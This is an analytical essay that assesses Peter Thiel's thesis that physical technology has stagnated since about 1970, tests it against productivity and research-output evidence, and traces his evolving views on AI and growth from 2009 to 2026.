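# Peter Thiel's stagnation thesis and his case against AI safety regulation

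## What Thiel means by stagnation

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-mining company Palantir, and bought a tenth of Facebook for $500,000 in 2004. He also writes and lectures on politics, religion and the history of technology. The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine that interviewed him in 2026, calls him a major intellectual influence on Vice President J.D. Vance.

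Thiel's stagnation thesis is that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply, though not stopped, since about 1970. He now uses it to argue against AI safety regulation, meaning rules that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These rules range from testing and audits to limits or halts on development.

Thiel has sometimes talked as if stagnation meant a standstill, but when questioned he claims only that progress has slowed. At a conference in Aspen in 2011, he described progress overall as "stalled out", according to Innovation Toronto's *Peter Thiel says the United States no longer cares much about science*. In *A Conversation with Peter Thiel*, a 2012 interview, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought up the computing boom of the 1980s, and Thiel replied that his claim was "not that there has been no technological progress, just deceleration". A list of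 recent inventions therefore does not refute him. A critic would have to show that physical technology has kept improving at roughly its old rate.

Thiel uses "bits" and "atoms" as shorthand for where progress continued and where it slowed. Bits are computing and the internet, where he grants enormous progress. Atoms are physical technology, and *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) lists energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel as the fields he finds disappointing. The distinction is a little rough, since Thiel counts microchips as bits although they are physical objects. It is closer to a division between professions. He told Tom Simonite of MIT Technology Review that most branches of engineering other than computing had been bad careers to enter since the 1970s, including nuclear, chemical, mechanical and even electrical engineering. He told Fukuyama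 that finance might be another exception, and remarked that some people think it has innovated too much.

### The manifesto and the flying cars

The idea grew out of a bet on oil. After eBay bought PayPal in 2002, Thiel relaunched his hedge fund around the theory that the world was running out of oil and had no easy substitute, which Parloff calls the first glimmer of the thesis. According to Parloff, Thiel argued for it in essays, talks and debates from about 2008. The Harvard Salient dates its first public statement to 2011. The thesis did find an audience that year. The economist Tyler Cowen published *The Great Stagnation* and dedicated it to Thiel, and Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put out a manifesto headed "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's limit for a message at the time.

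*Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters* (Virani, 2013) points out that Bruce Gibney, a partner at the firm, wrote the manifesto. People usually credit that line to Thiel, and the misattribution matters a little because Gibney's argument differs from the one Thiel makes today.

Gibney began Founders Fund's *What happened to the future?* with investment returns. From the 1960s to the 1990s, venture capital funds made good money by backing semiconductors, personal computers and genetic engineering before anyone knew whether these would work. From 1999 on, the industry's average and median returns were negative. Gibney blamed investors for moving to safer and smaller ideas, until venture capital became "a funder of features, widgets, irrelevances". The future people had expected in the 1960s had not arrived. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, a price that had hardly changed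 in half a century. Crossing the Atlantic was taking longer, for the first time since the Industrial Revolution. The number of new drugs each year was well below its average for the previous quarter-century. Gibney named computers and communications as major exceptions and dismissed the idea that the internet had run its course.

He explained the lag partly by arguing that the other technologies "never received the sustained funding lavished on the electronics industries". This is an investor's explanation, and it comes from a document that also had to attract founders and money to a fund. Regulation is only a small part of it.

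### "The End of the Future"

Thiel gave the fuller case himself in "The End of the Future", a 3 October 2011 essay in the conservative magazine National Review (The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?* gives the date). He measured progress against what he called the "admittedly lofty hopes" of the 1950s and 1960s, but the essay switches between this standard and the actual pace of progress in those decades. Only a comparison with the actual pace can show whether progress has slowed, because a technology can fall short of what people once hoped for and still be improving as fast as it ever did.

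Thiel made that comparison most directly with travel speed. Sailing ships got faster from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, railways in the nineteenth, and cars and aircraft in the twentieth. In 2003 the airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, and the top speed available to passengers fell. Airport security after the attacks of September 2001 made journeys slower still. Thiel recalled a 1964 magazine cover with the question of who would fly its readers at 2,000 miles an hour. The measure is vivid but narrow, because it tracks the fastest flight passengers can buy and leaves out how many people fly, how safely and at what price.

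Thiel turned from speed to energy because people usually blame slower travel on the cost of fuel. Pollack's *Whither Hence?*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, gives the figures Thiel relied on. After inflation, oil cost more in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80 under President Carter. In 1974 President Nixon had called for full American energy independence by 1980, while in 2011 President Obama was calling for one-third independence from oil by 2020. Nuclear power, promoted in 1954 as a source of electricity "too cheap to meter", had lost out to environmentalism and worries about the spread of nuclear weapons. Clean technology was too expensive, and Thiel feared that the alternative to expensive oil would be dirtier coal. With Fukuyama, he also cited the economist Julian Simon's 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that a basket of commodities would get cheaper over the next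 decade. Simon won, but Thiel argued that Ehrlich would have won the same bet, on a rolling ten-year basis, since 1993.

Thiel was less sure about medicine. He saw far fewer blockbuster drugs on the way and listed three possible reasons without choosing among them: obstruction by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), poor work by biologists, and the complexity of the human body. The large drug companies were about to lose around a third of their revenue within three years as patents expired, and they were closing research departments that had produced little. He also cited life expectancy figures, which Wang collects in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*. Life expectancy for American men was 67.1 years in 1970, 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010. The gain slowed mildly, from 4.7 years over the first two decades to 3.8 over the next two.

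These indicators slowed at different times. Wang quotes Thiel dating the end of rapid progress to the late 1960s or early 1970s, yet Concorde flew until 2003, and the essay's break in farming comes at 1980, with grain yields up 126 per cent from 1950 to 1980 and 47 per cent over the next three decades. "About 1970" is best taken as a rough midpoint of several slowdowns. Pollack, who found the essay slightly too gloomy, suspected that progress always comes in steps, with a burst after each major invention and then a levelling-off while people explore what it made possible. On that view, a levelling-off that lasts decades needs no special explanation.

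### Judging progress from outside

Thiel knew that a few examples prove little. In the essay's opening pages, which appear in Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2011), he argued that a single field can take half a lifetime to master, so nobody can compare the rate of progress in nanotechnology, cryptography, superstring theory and "610 other disciplines". Only the people who work in a field are able to judge it, and their careers and grants depend on its looking healthy. Thiel said he had come to suspect that scientists in almost all fields were politicians in disguise.

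If outsiders cannot check a claim that a science is advancing quickly, they also cannot check Thiel's claim that it has stalled, and he is himself an outsider to most of the fields he discusses. He therefore looked at the economy, which is easier to measure. He reasoned that real progress in technology ought to make people richer, so if people have not become much richer, perhaps there has not been much progress. The "perhaps" is his own, and he allowed that other factors might offset the effect.

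The essay's central economic fact is therefore that American wages, after inflation, have broadly stagnated since 1973, when oil prices quadrupled. At Aspen, Thiel said that the median wage had risen 10 per cent since 1973 on the government's measure of inflation, and not at all on other measures. He told Fukuyama that the mean had risen by perhaps 20 to 25 per cent. Wang quotes a starker comparison from one of Thiel's talks: average incomes rose 350 per cent from 1932 to 1972, or about 3.8 per cent a year, and 22 per cent from 1972 to 2012, or about 0.5 per cent a year. The first period's growth rate is higher partly because it starts near the bottom of the Great Depression.

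A mean that rises faster than the median also points to growing inequality. Fukuyama suggested that this was the better explanation, and that new technology had kept appearing but its rewards had gone to the highly educated. Thiel agreed that inequality had increased but called it "a secondary truth" compared with stagnation.

Computing advanced spectacularly over the same decades, but typical pay stayed flat. Thiel's explanation was that "the progress in computers and the failure in energy" had roughly cancelled out. Computers let people produce more in an hour, but more expensive energy raised the cost of nearly everything they bought, so the typical worker ended up about where he had started. Thiel compared this to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. This was a rough judgement, and he did not put a figure on either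 effect. The explanation also weakens his use of the wage data. If flat wages are the result of a large gain from computers and a large loss from energy, they are evidence of trouble in energy but provide little evidence about medicine, transport or the rest of the world of atoms.

Thiel thought that whether progress had slowed mattered for both finance and politics. He wrote that credit is a claim on future income, and that lenders and borrowers before the 2008 crash had taken easy progress for granted. In his account, when the technology shares of the 1990s failed to deliver it, investors borrowed money to seek the same returns in property. A few months later he told Fukuyama that democratic politics works by compromises that leave most people better off most of the time, and that without growth, some people can gain only if others lose.

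### From what to why

For a short while, Thiel declined to say what had caused the slowdown. When McCullagh (2011), in *Talking tech with Peter Thiel, investor and philanthropist (Q&A)*, asked him whether energy was a harder problem than chip design, Thiel answered that he had tried to avoid the question of why things had slowed down. He wanted people to agree that there was a slowdown before they argued about its causes, because people on the right would blame environmentalism and people on the left would blame Reagan and financial engineering.

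Later in the same interview, however, Thiel said that the internet had been the one area of technological growth because it had been "the one unregulated area", and that regulation had badly stalled the others, energy above all. By February 2012 he was telling Fukuyama that environmentalism had in effect forbidden scientists to experiment with physical things and left them only bits. In this version, the distinction between bits and atoms marks both where progress slowed and where the rules were strict, so the pattern starts to look like evidence that regulation caused the slowdown.

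Thiel's account of what has stagnated had changed little by his 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient. He said that the word "technology" now usually means computers, whereas in 1967 it would also have meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution in farming. He still cited Concorde, slower gains in life expectancy and disappointing incomes, and still admitted that progress is extremely difficult to measure, though he called this "no excuse for nihilism". He no longer used the price of oil, a prominent measure in 2011, and put more weight on a calculation about scientists. Universities turn out around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, he said, so even if science were advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist would be 99 per cent less productive. The arithmetic is right, given the premise, but it describes progress per researcher, which can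 collapse while total progress holds steady.

Thiel's focus has shifted to why stagnation happened. He distinguished between a "nature" explanation, in which earlier generations had picked the low-hanging fruit, and a "nurture" explanation, in which the culture had become averse to risk and science had become "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". He leans towards the second and calls it more optimistic, presumably because a culture can change back. He traced the risk aversion to the atomic bomb, after which people began to wonder whether science was a trap humanity had built for itself. He set aside lack of money, Gibney's explanation in 2011, as a cause of stagnation in science because science funding has gone up a lot.

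Thiel then tied that fear to the Antichrist, a figure from Christian prophecy. He uses the term to mean a person or system that gains world power by promising safety from catastrophe, and he told the magazine that the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety". The Catholic Herald (2026) explains that, in Thiel's view, new technology keeps power divided among rival states, so a world too frightened to invent would drift towards a single state.

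Thiel had thus developed most of his argument about AI before he applied it to AI. The full argument is set out below in order, and a reader can accept any of the early steps without accepting the later ones.

1. Progress in the world of atoms has slowed sharply since about 1970.
2. Regulation and fear of technology are a large part of the cause.
3. A society without growth turns zero-sum, with each group gaining only at another's expense, and then authoritarian.
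4. AI is the main field that is still advancing.
5. AI safety regulation would choke that field and, in order to work, would need a world government.

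## Whether progress slowed, and whether regulation is to blame

Economists usually test a claim like Thiel's with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In an example from Cowen and Southwood's *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019), output grows by ten units, and extra land, labour and capital account for nine of them. The remaining unit is the growth in total factor productivity, which economists hope reflects new ideas.

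The Congressional Budget Office (2023) estimates its trend for American businesses outside farming, after smoothing out booms and recessions:

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% |
| 1974–1981 | 0.8% |
| 1982–1990 | 1.1% |
| 1991–2007 | 1.5% |
| 2008–2022 | 0.9% |

At 1.9 per cent a year productivity doubles in about 37 years, and at 0.9 per cent it takes about 77. Growth slowed greatly but did not stop, which fits the careful version of Thiel's thesis. Between 1991 and 2007 the growth rate recovered a good part of its earlier fall, so the decline was not continuous.

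The choice of baseline also matters, because Thiel is comparing the present with the period when American output per hour grew fastest. According to Kendrick's *Survey of the Factors Contributing to the Decline in U.S. Productivity Growth*, annual growth in output per hour rose gradually from about 0.5 per cent in the early nineteenth century to a peak of 3.5 per cent in 1948–66, then fell to about 1 per cent in 1973–78.

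Productivity has grown a little faster recently than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts average growth at 0.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 per cent from 2019 to 2025. Growth in single years is too erratic to support a conclusion. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a rise of 3.9 per cent in 2021, a fall of 1.1 per cent in 2022 and a rise of 0.8 per cent in 2025. The only figures for 2026 are for output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. It rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

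The 2010s may also look worse than they were. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put growth in output per hour at 1.1 per cent a year for 2010–19, the slowest decade on record. They estimate that it would have been 1.9 per cent without the after-effects of the recession, as firms rehired workers they had laid off. They conclude that concern about American stagnation is overstated. This is a notable concession from Robert Gordon, whose *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* is the best-known scholarly case that the great inventions are behind us. Still, 1.9 per cent is below the 2.4 per cent average for 1950–2009.

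### What the productivity figures miss

Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, so it cannot separate progress in the physical world ("atoms") from progress in computing ("bits"). It is also an imperfect measure of technology, because some of the gains from new technology are counted as labour, resources or investment instead. Cowen and Southwood point out that a new painkiller that gets people back to work counts as extra labour, and a better way of finding oil counts as extra oil. When a hospital buys its surgeons better equipment, statisticians record an investment and may never record the innovation behind it. New ideas can also take many years to raise productivity, so the gains of 2018 may come from something people learned in 2004 or even 1983.

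These distortions would create a false slowdown only if they had grown. The more serious objection is that they have, because so much recent improvement is free to the user or hard to price. Cowen and Southwood doubt that this explains much. People pay for "free" internet services when they buy phones and connections, and earlier inventions such as penicillin were also worth far more than they cost. In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, they also point out that the slowdown began in 1973, before there was much of a tech sector to mismeasure. Countries with smaller tech sectors slowed down too, and even the American tech sector is too small to account for the whole gap.

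Some of what GDP omits makes growth look better than it was. Cowen and Southwood report that unpaid household services were worth about 37 per cent of GDP in 1965 and 23 per cent in 2017. As people moved from housework into paid jobs, GDP included their new work without subtracting the housework they had stopped doing. GDP also largely omits improvements such as cleaner air and water, which makes growth look worse than it was.

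### More researchers, less progress from each

A second body of evidence concerns research productivity, the amount of progress obtained per researcher. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. For the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, while slower growth accounts for a factor of less than two.

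Research productivity halves every 13 years on average, as *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) summarises it, so a country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular industries and firms. Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

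Thiel makes a cruder version of this calculation using PhDs, and he also gave it in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He reasons that if there are 100 times as many PhDs as in 1924 and progress is no faster, each PhD is 99 per cent less productive. The figure of 100 is his rough guess. He also treats a count of PhDs as a count of researchers, although many inventors of the 1920s had no doctorate and many people with doctorates today do no research.

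"The same rate" can also mean the same percentage growth or the same absolute growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. One per cent of a rich economy is a much bigger addition than one per cent of a poor one. But the average scientist's productivity has still fallen sharply when growth is measured in absolute terms. If productivity in the economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year for a century, it would now be about 4.4 times as high, and the same percentage growth would add 4.4 times as much each year. The average PhD would then be about 96 per cent less productive instead of 99.

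The calculation does not show why output per scientist fell, and the more careful research has the same difficulty. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) argues that Bloom and colleagues rest their conclusion on an assumption their data do not support, that adding researchers speeds up progress appreciably at any given time. If that assumption is right, ideas must have become harder to find, because so many more researchers did not produce faster growth. Otherwise, the extra researchers may have added little, perhaps because they duplicated one another's work or because their institutions wasted their time. Thiel prefers this second kind of explanation, which the data neither rule out nor favour. The economist Benjamin Jones offers a third, the "burden of knowledge", in which each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything because earlier generations succeeded.

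Cowen and Southwood find that measures of progress per person have mostly slowed, while measures of total progress are mostly healthy. World output rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to more than $80 trillion, and new technologies now spread between countries in years rather than generations. Thiel would call much of this copying. In *Zero to One*, his book about startups, he distinguishes spreading existing inventions from creating new ones, and he counts only the creation of new ones as progress. Cowen and Southwood are less sure that the distinction is clear, because China had to work out for itself how to reform without collapsing, which nobody in the West knew how to do.

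Attempts to measure scientific progress directly have not settled whether it slowed. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a 2023 paper in Nature that examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become far less "disruptive" since the 1950s. The finding came up in congressional hearings, but Nature then published a follow-up disputing it.

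### The golden age as people saw it

The journalist Virginia Postrel disputed Thiel's contrast between a confident past and a timid present. In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (Bloomberg View, 2014), she collected signs of worry from the supposed golden age. Time magazine warned in February 1961 that automation was destroying jobs. At least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured menacing or out-of-control computers. A majority of Americans thought the Apollo programme was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the landing.

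Her best example is the management writer Peter Drucker, who complained in 1967 that the economy had "apparently gone sterile". He thought growth came mainly from industries whose technology had been well known since before 1913, and that only the computer offered much hope of something new. This is very nearly Thiel's thesis, and Drucker proposed it towards the end of the fastest productivity growth on record. His mistake does not show that Thiel is wrong too, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone's sense of stagnation without figures to support it.

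Postrel's evidence is about public mood, and the productivity slowdown does not depend on how people felt in 1961. She also conceded part of Thiel's case, writing that politics had made it harder to innovate with atoms than with bits. She disagreed with him about the remedy, arguing that grand projects would not restore people's belief in the future. In her view, people had held that belief because vaccines, air conditioning and wash-and-wear clothes had made their own lives better, and they lost it partly for good reasons, such as freeways that destroyed neighbourhoods.

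### What has moved since 2011

Some parts of the thesis have held up better than others. Gibney's manifesto put the price of reaching orbit at about $19,000 a kilogram, almost unchanged in half a century. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), by the NASA engineer Harry Jones, gives a similar average of $18,500 for 1970 to 2000, but $2,720 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, or 85 per cent less. The Falcon 9 figure is an advertised price for a full rocket, and many customers pay more per kilogram, but launch prices are no longer flat.

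Solar power has changed even more. In a 2011 essay, Thiel dismissed clean technology as too expensive. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost 46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023, adjusted for inflation. New drug approvals by the FDA's drug centre also roughly doubled, from about 23 a year in 2001 to 2010 to about 46 a year in 2015 to 2024. But the number of approvals doesn't measure how much good each drug does, and companies spent far more on research in the later period.

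"Atoms are stuck" was a fair description of rockets in 2011 but no longer is. These gains have not yet restored the productivity growth of the 1950s and 1960s, because launching rockets is a tiny industry and cheap solar panels take time to change what a whole economy pays for energy. The first step of Thiel's argument is reasonably accurate about the average pace of American progress since the early 1970s, but much less accurate as a description of every physical technology today.

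### Thiel's explanations

In the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel raised the question of why progress had slowed. He said that "why questions are overdetermined", meaning that there are more than enough causes to explain an outcome, and he offered four for the slowdown.

He began with regulation, which he said he always likes to bring up as a libertarian. If the government regulated video games the way the FDA regulates drugs, he said, "we'd still all just be playing Pong". The comparison is weak. A bad drug can kill, and patients often cannot tell whether a drug works until somebody runs a trial, which is a large part of what the FDA requires. Players find out at once that a game is bad, and they lose little by trying it. He also assumes that drugs would have improved as fast as games if the rules had allowed it, which is the point in dispute.

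He next proposed that schools no longer teach people to become scientists. This is hard to reconcile with his point about PhDs, since universities are producing far more scientists than before. He would have to mean that the training has got worse.

Thiel's next explanation for the slowdown was Cowen's "low-hanging fruit" argument, that the easy discoveries had already been made. He allowed that it might be true, but also wondered whether it was a self-serving excuse for baby boomers who had achieved less than their parents. He had come to think the last explanation, fear of what technology might do, was very important.

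### Nuclear power and medicine

Nuclear power should be the best case for blaming regulation, because American plants became much more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s as safety rules multiplied. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that rise. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

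These results do not rule out regulation as a cause. Some of the extra supervision surely existed to satisfy inspectors, and a rule that changes halfway through construction leaves workers idle. But poor management and designs that builders had to adapt to each site also cost a lot of money. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared several countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) and found much milder increases outside the United States, and falling costs in South Korea, so nuclear power did not have to be expensive. South Korea regulates its reactors too, however, so its falling costs may have more to do with building one design many times than with having fewer rules.

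For drugs, the turning point was a 1962 law that required American companies to prove that a new drug worked as well as that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and he blamed the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Those figures suggest that something common to both countries roughly tripled the research cost of a new drug, and that stricter American rules roughly doubled it again.

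Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, so the decline started before the 1962 law. They count cautious regulators among the causes, but they also stress that a new drug has to beat all the good, cheap ones already available, which is close to Cowen's argument about low-hanging fruit.

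### From two industries to a whole economy

Regulation did slow some fields, and in medicine the effect was large. That doesn't show that it caused the general slowdown, and estimates of its effect there are smaller. *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth* (Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze, 1979) found that output per hour grew about a third as fast in 1973–78 as in 1948–65. It cites the economist Edward Denison, who estimated that by 1975 new rules on pollution and workplace safety had reduced output per unit of input by about 1.4 per cent compared with 1967. Spread over eight years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, whereas trend productivity growth fell by about 1.1 points after 1973.

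Wayne Gray found a bigger effect in *The Cost of Regulation* (1987), which looked only at manufacturing. He attributed about 30 per cent of that sector's productivity slowdown in the 1970s to workplace safety and environmental regulation. Even by his estimate, most of the slowdown had other causes. Both estimates include what firms spent on reducing air pollution but leave out the benefits of cleaner air.

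Thiel can reasonably reply that such studies measure what rules cost existing factories and leave out the inventions that nobody attempted. A supersonic airliner that no one built does not appear in Denison's accounts. But no one can measure this loss, so it could be huge or trivial.

Other evidence also suggests that regulation was not the main cause. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s without a general rollback of the rules made in the 1970s, and rich countries with different regulations slowed down as well. The computer chip is the most awkward case for Thiel, who treats computing as the field that advanced because nobody regulated it. Progress got harder there too, as chip designers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace. It continued because companies kept paying for more research, which is closer to Gibney's explanation in the 2011 manifesto than to Thiel's.

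### The case for fear

Fear could have slowed progress even without regulation, by putting people off dangerous fields before any official wrote a rule. In Thiel's account, perhaps "going very slow was better than racing towards Armageddon". He did not measure this effect, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could. The explanation fits nuclear power well, but it does not obviously fit the many fields that slowed without frightening anybody, or explain why a fear that dates from 1945 took until the 1970s to affect productivity.

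Thiel then complained of living among decades-old buildings in a society where nothing happens, but conceded that a world like that of *The Jetsons*, the cartoon about a space-age family, might have destroyed itself. He recalled President Kennedy facing down the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and asked whether that would have worked every time.

If that is right, the world needed part of the slowdown to survive. A critic of regulation would then have to show, field by field, that the danger was too small to justify the caution.

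## Why Thiel came to see AI as the one remaining frontier

Thiel accepts that some technologies could end in catastrophe, but in the second half of his October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution he said, "It's even more dangerous to have a society where there's zero growth." He had in mind the Club of Rome, the international group behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that economic growth would run into physical limits. His intuition was that a country that fully adopted such a programme would become "a zero sum nasty Malthusian society", where people fight over a fixed supply of wealth, and would move towards autocracy and totalitarian rule.

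Thiel had explained the mechanism ten years earlier to the conservative writer Bill Kristol, in a July 2014 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol. Members of Congress, he said, pass bills that give something to everyone except those who won't cooperate. This works well as long as the total is growing. Once it stops, members have much less reason to cooperate, because one group's gain has to come out of another's share. Thiel said the Western world had enjoyed about 250 years of growth, and the one decade when growth suffered a real shock, the 1930s, put enormous strain on every constitutional democracy. He wondered whether the American system could work at all without growth.

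He has since used the idea to explain much of American politics. In a 2016 conversation with Comment, a Christian magazine, he described Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders as offering two versions of the same austerity. In Trump's version there are only so many good jobs, so the country has to keep immigrants out, and in Sanders's there is only so much wealth, so the country has to redistribute it. In his 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, he said inheritance matters less when an economy grows fast, because most wealth has yet to be created. If stagnation continues, he expects inherited wealth to become the main measure of economic success for people now in their teens and twenties, and others to resent them for it.

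Thiel's dates sometimes weaken his argument. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reports him saying that American polarisation began to increase in the late 1960s, when stagnation started, and that the two are inherently linked. But the late 1960s were boom years, and the productivity slowdown is usually dated to 1973. The bitter fights over Vietnam and civil rights came at the end of the fastest growth on record.

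### Whether democracies need growth

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the fullest scholarly case for a view like Thiel's in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with those around them. When most people are living better than they used to, they care less about keeping ahead of their neighbours and become more willing to support tolerance, fair treatment of minorities and democratic institutions. When living standards stall, that willingness declines, and Friedman thought this could happen even in countries that were already rich. His evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, for example, he connects the hard times of the 1880s and 1890s with the spread of racial segregation laws, and the post-war boom with the civil rights movement.

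Friedman's main exception is the 1930s, the decade Thiel relies on. The Depression was as severe in the United States as almost anywhere, and Americans responded by electing Franklin Roosevelt and building a welfare state. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke compared election results across countries and found that long depressions did help the far right. The effect was strongest in countries with a short history of democracy and where extremist parties already had a foothold, which describes Germany but not the United States.

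Japan is the usual counterexample. Since its property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s, output per person has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average and real wages have barely changed. Yet it still holds free elections, and Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates it well above the United States. Thiel described Japan and Western Europe to Kristol as pessimistic, a much milder criticism than calling them autocratic.

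Italy is a harder test because growth there did stop, and output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Politics became angrier, and in 2018 two populist parties, the Five Star Movement and the League, together won half the vote. But Italian governments still lost elections and left office.

Thiel could answer that Japan and Italy sold to, and borrowed technology from, a world that was still growing. Nobody has seen what happens when growth stops everywhere, at least since the Industrial Revolution, so his worst case is untested. It is also far from the slowdown he describes. The first step of his argument is about slower growth and the third is about no growth, and American output per person still rises in most years. The gap is smaller for a typical worker whose pay has barely risen, and Friedman's mechanism depends on what most people experience rather than on the national total.

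Growth doesn't guarantee freedom either. After 2015 Poland's Law and Justice party took control of much of the court system while the economy was among the faster-growing in the European Union. China is a bigger problem for the argument. In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines And Xi, The CCP*, an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2023), Thiel himself said that China was growing faster than the United States and that everyone there "is monitored at all times in all places".

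The evidence supports the first half of step three better than the second. Long stagnation seems to make politics harsher, but it has mostly brought down democracies that were young or already weak.

### Thiel on AI, from 2009 to 2026

Thiel connected growth with AI before he published the stagnation thesis. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes that he was an early funder of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. In October 2009 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people. According to The New Atlantis, which reported the talk live, he read out a list of possible disasters and asked for a show of hands. About 10 per cent of the audience worried that robots would kill humans, and about 30 per cent that the Singularity would take too long, which got a laugh. Thiel thought the delay might be the most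 dangerous of all. He argued that people had borrowed against growth that had not happened yet, so stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

The magazine's reporter asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits, and he said people would have to deal with that when it came. The reporter then wondered why speeding up innovation was so important if a collapse was coming anyway. That is a good objection to the argument about debt, since faster growth also encourages more borrowing. It is weaker against the argument about zero-sum politics, because each decade of growth would make bargaining easier during that decade, whatever happened later.

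The 2011 Founders Fund manifesto counted AI among technology's disappointments. Gibney wrote that nobody had "anything approaching a general artificial intelligence", meaning a machine able to do the whole range of human mental work, and that this would have surprised futurists thirty years earlier. He said the field was poorly funded, even though powerful AI would probably be among "the most important and lucrative technological advances in history". Computer processors had improved more steadily than almost any other technology, he wrote, but their effect on productivity was hard to detect. He suspected that software was lagging behind hardware. Thiel's own firm was already warning that rapid progress in computing might not lift the rest of the economy.

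Thiel's public expectations of AI were modest for the next few years. According to Law & Liberty, he devoted most of the last session of his 2012 Stanford course to overcoming death through the Singularity, which would not arrive unless people worked for it. He dropped that emphasis when he turned the course into *Zero to One*. In an extract from the book, Thiel (2014) wrote that "only computers and communications have improved dramatically since midcentury", but he was talking about computers in general. He saw them as complements to human workers and, according to Shortform's summary, *Humans and Technology*, considered AI that could outdo people at everything too remote to worry about in this century. Asked whether he shared Elon Musk's fear of AI, he compared its arrival to aliens landing, where the first question would be whether they were friendly. He thought it unlikely to happen soon,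 according to the transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*.

He was most sceptical in May 2016, when he returned to Conversations with Bill Kristol. People had promised in 1970 and again in 1980 that computers would understand language within a decade, but he thought machine translation was still extremely far from matching human translators. (Google moved its translation service to neural networks later that year, and it improved sharply.) The most radical technology anyone could describe concretely was the self-driving car, which he guessed might add 5 per cent to GDP, and he called that "strangely unambitious".

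Thiel also suggested to Kristol that the excitement about AI was itself a symptom of stagnation. He thought the apparent optimism about computers hid a deep pessimism about what people could achieve in any other field, which left them waiting passively for a machine to solve their problems. This is a shrewd observation about the mood of investors, but it is little guide to whether the technology will work, because AI may succeed even if people pin their hopes on it out of disappointment with everything else.

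By 2018 he had a different worry, that AI favours centralised power. "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing," he said at Stanford, as quoted by CTOvision, "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." He reasoned that cryptocurrencies move money out of a government's control, while AI rewards whoever can collect the most data about the most people. This is hard to reconcile with his case for growth. He wants growth because he fears that stagnation ends in centralised power, yet he now looks for it in a field that he thinks has the same tendency. He has not resolved this, though he told Cowen in 2024 that it was up to people which way they pushed a technology.

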